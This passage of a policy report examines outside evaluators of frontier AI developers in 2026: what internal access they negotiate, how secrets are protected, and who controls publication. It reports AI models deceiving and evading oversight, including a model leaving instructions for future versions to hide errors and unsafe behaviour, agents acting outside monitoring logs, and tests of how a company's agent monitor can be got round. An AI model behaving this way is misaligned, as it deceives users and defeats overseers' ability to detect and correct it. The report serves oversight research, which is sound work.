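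Refusing immunity was sensible given how unreliable evaluations still are. But the law leaves some room for argument, because it makes the fact that an audit took place relevant and does not mention the result. A developer will want to show that it hired an auditor, and plaintiffs will want to know what the auditor found and what the developer did next.

An outside report of unmonitored agents, such as the one METR and Redwood published in October, would clearly be useful in a case like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November. Developers' lawyers will have noticed this, and some may advise their clients to ask evaluators for a phone call instead of a written report.

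## What internal access do evaluators get, and how is it negotiated?

Evaluators can tell a court, regulator or board only what the developer let them find out. The EU code requires adequate access for outside evaluators, but each developer negotiates the details with each evaluator, mostly in private.

### What an evaluator might ask for

The most familiar request is for access to the finished model, which lets evaluators test what users could do with it. They need other material to learn how the model came to behave as it does or how the company handles it internally.

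| Material | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | What can a user get this model to do? | How it came to behave that way |
| Checkpoints | When in training did an ability or a bad habit appear? | Why it appeared |
| Reasoning text | Did the model plan what it did, and did it think it was in a test? | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | What could someone make the model do by training it further? | Whether the company's safeguards work |
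| Training data and rewards | Did training encourage the behaviour, or prepare the model for the test? | Whether the lesson stuck |
| Code | What do the monitors and restrictions cover? | Whether staff run them as intended |
| Monitoring records | What has the developer noticed its models doing? | What the monitors missed |
| Incident files | What went wrong, and how did the company respond? | Incidents that nobody detected |
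| Staff interviews | What is missing from the documents, and where is it worth looking? | Whether the person is right, or candid |

A model may do well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down because it has no tendency to resist shutdown, or because the developer trained it to pass that kind of test. John Steidley, chief of staff at the nonprofit Palisade Research, has argued that evaluators need training data and evaluation logs to tell the difference, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Companies are reluctant to share either.

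Some of these materials are useful mainly because they reveal gaps in others. Northfield's monitoring records would have shown no problems, because the helpers' commands never reached the log. The evaluator could have found this gap by reading the code, but she needed the engineer to tell her which part to read.

Evaluators can also achieve a lot with written questions. In 2025, a follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to correct its claim about pressure on the chain of thought. METR did not need to work in Anthropic's office or use a company laptop to ask it.

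### Why testing the finished model is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, which only lets evaluators send inputs to a model and see its outputs. If they fail to draw out a dangerous ability, they can't tell whether the model lacks it or they haven't found the right prompt. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, which evaluators can use to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. They can also train the model further to see whether the ability surfaces. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, adds the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results, which help evaluators decide what to test.

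Charnock and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale for describing such access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, partly because the EU code does not define how much is appropriate. They suggest three levels:

- Access level 1 is black-box access to the model with minimal information about it.
- Access level 2 is grey-box access, meaning some view of the model's workings or some control over them, with substantial information.
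- Access level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

They treat the time allowed for an evaluation separately, which is sensible because four days of white-box access may be less useful than two months of more limited access. A common scale would help readers compare reports, but a single number can mislead when an evaluator gets a lot of one kind of access and little of another. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, sees a great deal of internal information but normally not the models' architecture, or the design of their internal structure.

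Outside evaluators often used to test only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for instance by running copies of itself without permission or corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. On this point Apollo cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), which followed an exercise with four companies in February and March. Finally, Apollo argues that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

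OpenAI has published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If later training had suppressed the habit, an evaluator with access only to the released model might never have learned of it, and would certainly not have learned when it started.

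Apollo's case for early access is strong, but its case for embedding evaluators is weaker. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for release, so a developer can share unfinished models without embedding anyone. An embedded team might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened even though OpenAI's own staff had employee-level access. Outsiders would have had to notice something that the staff had missed or thought unimportant. That is quite possible, since they would have had different priorities and no deadline to meet. Apollo would also benefit if developers accepted its argument, because it wants to do this work.

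### The arrangements of 2026

OpenAI hosted its first embedded evaluators in July, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors the company's own agents. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, so they assessed it as it was on the day they arrived.

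In October Anthropic described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Evaluators in the upper two tiers have more freedom to publish. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio could move up after its current review. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

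OpenAI organised its November agreements by question instead. Apollo is to assess whether models try to subvert their developers' control, METR is to look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce is to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", under which the evaluators can see what the agreed questions require and need permission for anything else. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail.

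| Arrangement | People and time | Place and equipment | Materials | Exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | On site with an escort, on OpenAI devices | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | The monitoring system as it stood by 21 July |
| METR at Anthropic, third tier | Six people, announced 15 October | Office space and Anthropic laptops | Internal systems and staff, much as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Customer data, legally privileged information and, normally, model architecture |
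| SecureBio at Anthropic, first tier | A review of one chapter | Not reported | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Other subjects |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Inside OpenAI, on its devices | Relevant code and data, checkpoints, reasoning text, rewards, monitoring systems and authorised staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
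| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Inside OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | On site, on OpenAI devices | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |

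Apollo's six people will have around 100 person-weeks, compared with about six in total for METR's and Redwood's researchers in the July pilot. METR has fewer people-related restrictions at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, and its scope is broader because it can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices generally.

Even the broadest access is of limited use to a team too small to exploit it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

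The volume of transcripts supports Krell's objection. Anthropic's search for further break-ins in August covered about 481 million of them. Six people each reviewing 200 a day for 80 working days would read 96,000, or about one in 5,000. METR will therefore have to search with software, quite possibly with AI models, and choose carefully where to look. That makes conversations with employees more valuable, because an employee can tell the team which 500 transcripts are worth reading. The objection is a good reason not to treat the team's work as a full audit of Anthropic, but a small team can still investigate a few important questions properly.

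### What the two sides bargain over

Developers worry most that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it withholds model architecture for this reason, since the same evaluators may also work for other companies. It also regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture when there is a strong enough reason, after internal approval.

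Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. A person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that this had caused disputes. In 2025, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into its newer models. Those figures would be valuable to a competitor, but evaluators also need them, because a large jump in computation makes it less safe to assume that a new model resembles the last one.

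Access to customer data should be easier to settle. The developer has promised its customers privacy, and an evaluator rarely needs to know who they are. But if she never sees real conversations, she may miss behaviour that does not occur in tests. The developer could give her a sample with identifying details removed. It could also run her search itself and give her the counts, but then she would have to trust its staff to run the search properly.

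The exclusion of legally privileged information could matter after an incident. Companies often ask lawyers to lead an internal investigation, and the lawyers' notes and advice may then be privileged. An evaluator should at least secure access to the underlying logs in advance, so that she can reconstruct what happened without the lawyers' notes and advice.

Attackers may also break into an evaluator's systems. In August, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information either time. These incidents were small, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but they show that attackers consider evaluators worth targeting. Developers have weaknesses too.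 The Financial Times found Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers, according to a headline from EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Evaluators want enough access to investigate what they find. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documentation, even when the developer would prefer to hide something unfavourable. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and openness about the limits of access. Private interviews matter because an engineer may not describe a colleague's mistake in front of a manager.

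The developer has the stronger position in these talks because it owns everything the evaluator wants to see and can invite someone else. The evaluator can refuse to take part, but then the public may get no outside assessment, or another organisation may accept worse terms. The evaluator's best leverage is publicity, which became more effective once Amodei and Altman had made public promises. A person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations told Reuters that the company had grown more open as the talks went on. That is a single anonymous account, but it fits the terms METR eventually got.

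### Ways of protecting secrets

Some protective measures hinder evaluators much more than others. Requiring them to use company devices is among the least disruptive. If an evaluator reads files only on a laptop that stays in the developer's building, an attacker who breaks into her own organisation will not find them there. The main drawback is that she loses her usual software, though Transluce has negotiated permission to use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI.

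An escort is a bigger nuisance, though it may be reasonable for a three-week visit in which outsiders attack a security system. Over four months, it would limit when evaluators could work and make employees less likely to speak freely. The rules for Apollo's contact with staff raise a similar difficulty. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, and formal conversations go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them, Boise State Public Radio reports.

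At Northfield, that rule might have prevented the discovery. The engineer mentioned helper agents in passing. If the evaluator had needed to stop him and contact his employer before asking what he meant, he might well have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. A confidentiality agreement would protect most of the same secrets and still leave the evaluator free to listen, because it restricts only what she can repeat.

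Developers can also vet evaluators' staff. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff it admits, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This is an ordinary precaution, but a developer could misuse it to exclude a known critic. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. This right covers access, redactions and similar terms, but not decisions about whether to release a model.

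METR separates its staff to limit leaks between rival developers. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, and that binding agreements cover the team itself. In February 2026 METR published a general account of how it protects confidential access and information. But if the team at Anthropic learns of a weakness that probably exists at OpenAI too, it may be unable to tell its colleagues there without Anthropic's permission. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to pass on urgent warnings without proprietary details.

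A stricter option is to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories. This is reasonable for individuals, perhaps with a gap of several months between assignments, because they cannot forget the training methods they have seen. Applying the rule to whole organisations would do more harm than good. METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the field is too small to replace it easily. Developers would also no longer be able to hire evaluators who know what good safeguards look like elsewhere.

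Technical solutions may resolve some of the conflict. The simplest is to let the evaluator send a program to the developer's computers, where it runs on the model's weights and returns only its results. The evaluator can then measure what happens inside the model without holding a copy. The developer has to check what the program could reveal, because it could be written to leak the weights piece by piece.

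Sometimes the evaluator has secrets as well. SecureBio might not want to give a developer its hardest questions about pathogens, both because the answers are dangerous and because the developer could train on them. A secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a processor, could protect both sides:

1. The two sides inspect a testing program and agree on what it may output, for example only a total score.
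2. The enclave produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, so each side can check that it is the agreed one.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with her questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score.

When a model is tested in an enclave, neither the evaluator nor the developer sees the other's material. This works only for tests the evaluator can specify in advance, and she would also need evidence that the model in the enclave is the one the developer uses.

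A developer could protect its records by giving the evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs on her first day. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the logs, and it reveals nothing useful about their contents. When she later gets permission to read a log, she can confirm that it is unchanged. But she cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the log was complete to begin with, and Northfield's log was already incomplete.

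These methods protect weights, test questions and files well, but they do little to help with the most contested part of the negotiations, which is whether an evaluator can look around freely, ask unplanned questions and get honest answers.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-level access. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights but said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

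The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said it would include the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions during the talks, Infobae reports.

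The two descriptions are compatible. The training run is OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and reinforcement learning is one part of training one model. Meinke and Chen seem to disagree mainly about whether this access is enough to start with. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how firm the limit is.

One run would be more useful for some of Apollo's four claims than for others. It is directly relevant to whether training encouraged subversion, although earlier stages of training could have encouraged it too. It is much less relevant to the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because that depends on what employees' agents did afterwards. OpenAI's original terms included behaviour that its monitors had flagged, but Apollo would also need to search ordinary records of internal use for attempts that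 the monitors missed. In a memo, researchers at Nightingale called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That seems likely for the claim about internal use unless OpenAI widens the scope.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of starting small. It told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says evaluators may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its announcement, as quoted by ITPro, promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which fairly describes the agreements. Under its agreement, METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the chosen run.

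Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had admitted credible evaluators without being forced to, but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz thought plausible, but it did not mention the pledge. He took the omission as a sign that the company might be backing away from the pledge.

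Real employees don't have unlimited access either, but an employee who assesses risk can usually ask a colleague an unexpected question and follow up on the answer without renegotiating the terms of her job. On paper, METR's team can do this at Anthropic outside a few excluded categories, although the public so far knows about the arrangement mainly from Anthropic's description. At OpenAI, evaluators have to ask the company before they go beyond an agreed list of models, records or people. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has therefore not kept the promise, though it could still do so.

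Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that uses broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will also publish its requests and which ones OpenAI approved or declined. If Apollo did the same, readers would not have to rely on either Meinke's account or Chen's.

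## Who controls what evaluators may publish?

An evaluator who gets all the access she asks for may still be unable to publish what she learned. Nearly every agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator gives the developer some control over the report. This control can take five forms, some of which let the developer hide far more than others.

- Approval of the whole report: the evaluator cannot publish until the developer agrees. Northfield could shelve the report on its 12 missing commands, or hold it back until the evaluator softened it, without ever naming a secret it was protecting.
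- Redaction of listed categories: the developer may remove certain kinds of information and nothing else. How much this protects the evaluator depends on the list. "Customer data" is narrow, whereas "non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to see.
- Accuracy review: the developer reads a draft and points out mistakes, and the evaluator decides what to change.
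- Delay: the evaluator has to wait, usually so that the developer can repair a weakness before attackers read about it. This is reasonable for a few weeks, but even a short delay can mean that the report arrives after the decision it concerns.
- Limits on using what staff say: the evaluator may hear something from an employee and still need the company's confirmation, or other evidence, before she can print it.

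A contract can combine several of these, and their names can be misleading. For example, a developer that may redact anything that isn't public has most of the power that a right to approve publication would give it.

### What a note about redactions adds

Suppose Northfield's evaluator concludes that the company's monitoring would probably catch an agent doing serious harm. She bases this partly on a count of helper agents, which are still rare, and partly on a list of the machines they run on. Northfield removes both from her report. She could then publish her conclusion in three ways.

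1. She prints the conclusion with no note. Readers assume that the evidence on the page is the evidence she had.
2. She adds: "Northfield removed evidence that was important to this conclusion." Readers now know that they are relying on her judgement, but can't tell whether Northfield was protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment.
3. She adds: "The removed evidence was a list of machines and a count of helper agents. The list would help an attacker, so removing it was justified. I see no such reason for removing the count." Readers now know what to ask Northfield for.

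The first version is entirely true but misleads readers. The second corrects that without revealing any secrets, which is why evaluators care so much about disclosing limits. The third is much more useful, but it requires the developer to let an evaluator criticise its redactions in public.

Anthropic has allowed something close to this for its own reports. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. However, METR was judging cuts to Anthropic's text, and evaluators have less freedom when the cuts are to their own text.

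### From approval to redaction

In the 2023 pilots, METR's predecessor had no right to report its findings outside the companies. By November 2025, METR could publish a detailed evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

METR explained in the report that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

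Some of the reasoning did depend on such information. METR estimated that, for the next six months, OpenAI's models would still fail more than half the time at programming tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. The estimate relied partly on an assumption about how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. METR wrote that confidential information from OpenAI had made it more confident in the 20-hour limit, but readers could not verify this.

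The next large exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report*, had better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026, and none of them had editorial control over the report. METR opened it by answering the question a sceptical reader would ask first, stating that, except where the text noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the report's conclusions.

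Progress was uneven, though. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, they could describe vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards in their report, but they had no independent right to tell readers what kind of information OpenAI had redacted. The report came out ten weeks after their visit ended.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

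The two organisations also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged worrying that a report OpenAI disliked might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

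Some readers disputed that such an investigation was independent, and the edits to tone and emphasis are the best evidence for their view. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR specifically assured readers that it had not changed its tone. Nine months later, on a much more embarrassing subject, it did change it. Emphasis also matters a great deal in an incident report, because a reader who learns on the first page that investigators had to ask twice for the transcripts will form a different impression from one who finds this in an appendix.

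The defence is that OpenAI's feedback may have made the report fairer, because OpenAI knew its own systems better than the investigators did. Ignoring a valid complaint about a misleading sentence doesn't make an evaluator more independent in any useful sense. METR and Redwood also volunteered the information that critics used against them.

The findings are probably sound, but nobody outside can know how the report would have read if the evaluators had not been worrying about future invitations. No publication clause could remove that worry, because it came from the developer's freedom not to invite them again. Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint that the companies hold all the bargaining power applies here. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made a similar complaint to Reuters, saying evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

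Publishing the draft from before the developer's comments would help readers judge the edits. METR did something similar in March 2026, with the roles reversed, when it published reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report. For an incident investigation, someone would first have to remove genuine secrets from the draft, but that wouldn't require hiding changes in tone.

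### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators editorial freedom. Reuters reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

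Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

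The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm some of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text, but it could still want broad powers to redact. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a clause, what the public can read depends largely on how the developer defines "confidential".

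In September, evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, protection from retaliation and broad access. On 14 October, METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment. METR accepts that developers will redact some material, but the evaluator keeps the right to disclose that they did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what they removed.

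A day later Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These are the best publication terms any developer has announced for an embedded team, and they come close to what Amodei promised.

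Anthropic's approval requirement for new evaluators is harder to defend. New evaluators are more likely to misunderstand something, but an accuracy review would catch most such mistakes without letting Anthropic block the report. New evaluators also have the least bargaining power, and one that hopes to become as trusted as METR has a reason to make its first report agreeable to Anthropic.

Older agreements also remained in force after the announcement. On 20 October, when Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, Anthropic still had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR said it expected different terms in future.

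### When an employee's word is not enough

Under the terms Apollo accepted from OpenAI in November, Apollo can use an OpenAI employee's statement in its reports only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo has independent support for it.

OpenAI has some justification for this rule, because an employee may be wrong about a system that another team runs, or may be repeating a rumour, and readers would tend to treat the remark as an admission by the company. The rule also does little harm when a remark leads to something the evaluator can check. After Northfield's engineer mentioned helper agents, the evaluator ran her 100 tests and could then publish the result without quoting him.

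It does more harm when the remark is itself the evidence. Suppose an engineer tells her that his manager asked him to skip a safety check before a deadline. There may be no document to support this, and Northfield would have to confirm an accusation against one of its own managers before she could publish it. Asking Northfield to confirm it might also reveal who told her. She could perhaps interview three more engineers, but the rule would be of little use if Northfield did not count their agreement as independent support.

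In its November review of Anthropic, METR reported that, according to the company's staff, AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was not yet making fully autonomous contributions. Under Apollo's rule, METR would have needed either Anthropic's confirmation or other evidence to publish this. Anthropic would probably have confirmed it, since it is fairly reassuring. Companies have less reason to confirm alarming statements, so the rule could make reports more reassuring than the interviews were.

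A fairer rule would let the evaluator print an unconfirmed statement, label it as unconfirmed, and print the company's reply beside it.

| Arrangement | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| 2023 pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic | Nondisclosure agreements; no right to report findings outside the companies |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, spring 2026 | No editorial control by the four companies; METR disclosed whether redactions mattered |
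| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | OpenAI could redact; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI redacted non-public information and gave feedback on the draft |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part; it did neither |
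| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No prior approval; limited redactions |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Anthropic may comment on reports and approve them |
| METR on Anthropic's pace of development, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent support |
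| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |

### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

These terms faced their hardest test so far on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the acceleration could become self-reinforcing, and safety work would have less time to catch up.

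According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and had test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic used it, headcounts, and internal surveys. According to METR's summary of this material, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

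METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This number is less certain than it looks. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

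METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR saw nothing likely to halt progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within the team.

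The access clearly improved what the public knew. A document accompanying one of Anthropic's released models had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

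METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it had not reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was only just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and Anthropic let it publish that conclusion.

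### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions freely and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

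Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still assessing the pros and cons.

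The roadmap argument is plausible. If Anthropic has tried ten ways of using AI in research and two of them work, a rival that learned which two could skip the other eight. But the commercial and safety reasons favour the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have cut as much for safety alone. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

The flotation also makes it harder to credit Anthropic for allowing METR to publish an alarming headline, because investors may have liked that the company was improving its products twice as fast. The criticism of the August risk report is better evidence that Anthropic tolerates unwelcome conclusions, since no company gains from a finding that it understated a risk.

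Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general case against hidden evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods, that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies was premature.

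The November review supports her argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. When specialists with full access are this unsure, other specialists need to see the evidence. Zvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, on which METR had changed its mind several times. This leaves readers with the least evidence for the most important conclusion about the coming year.

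Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood. Until METR's evidence is public, outsiders who want to check that analysis will have to rely mostly on what Anthropic chooses to release.

Information that would help attackers is easier to deal with than information that would help rivals. Anyone who knew how OpenAI's agents could act unmonitored could have exploited the gap, so METR and Redwood had good reason to keep the details private at first. But such details are much less useful to an attacker once the developer has fixed the fault, and somebody can then safely check the fix and publish what was withheld. Trade secrets also lose value as rivals make the same discoveries, but more slowly. Developers could therefore set an expiry date for each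 redaction, perhaps a year ahead, and have to justify any extension.

That would not help anyone who has to decide now. For them, the better remedy is to show the unredacted report to people with no product to sell, such as staff at CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and let them say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Zvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a clumsy way to get a 100-page document that Anthropic could hand over, but it would not depend on Anthropic's consent.

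## Does it matter who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator who is free to publish whatever she likes can still lose money by doing so. How much she loses depends partly on who pays her, but more on who decides whether she gets her next job.

### What an adverse report costs

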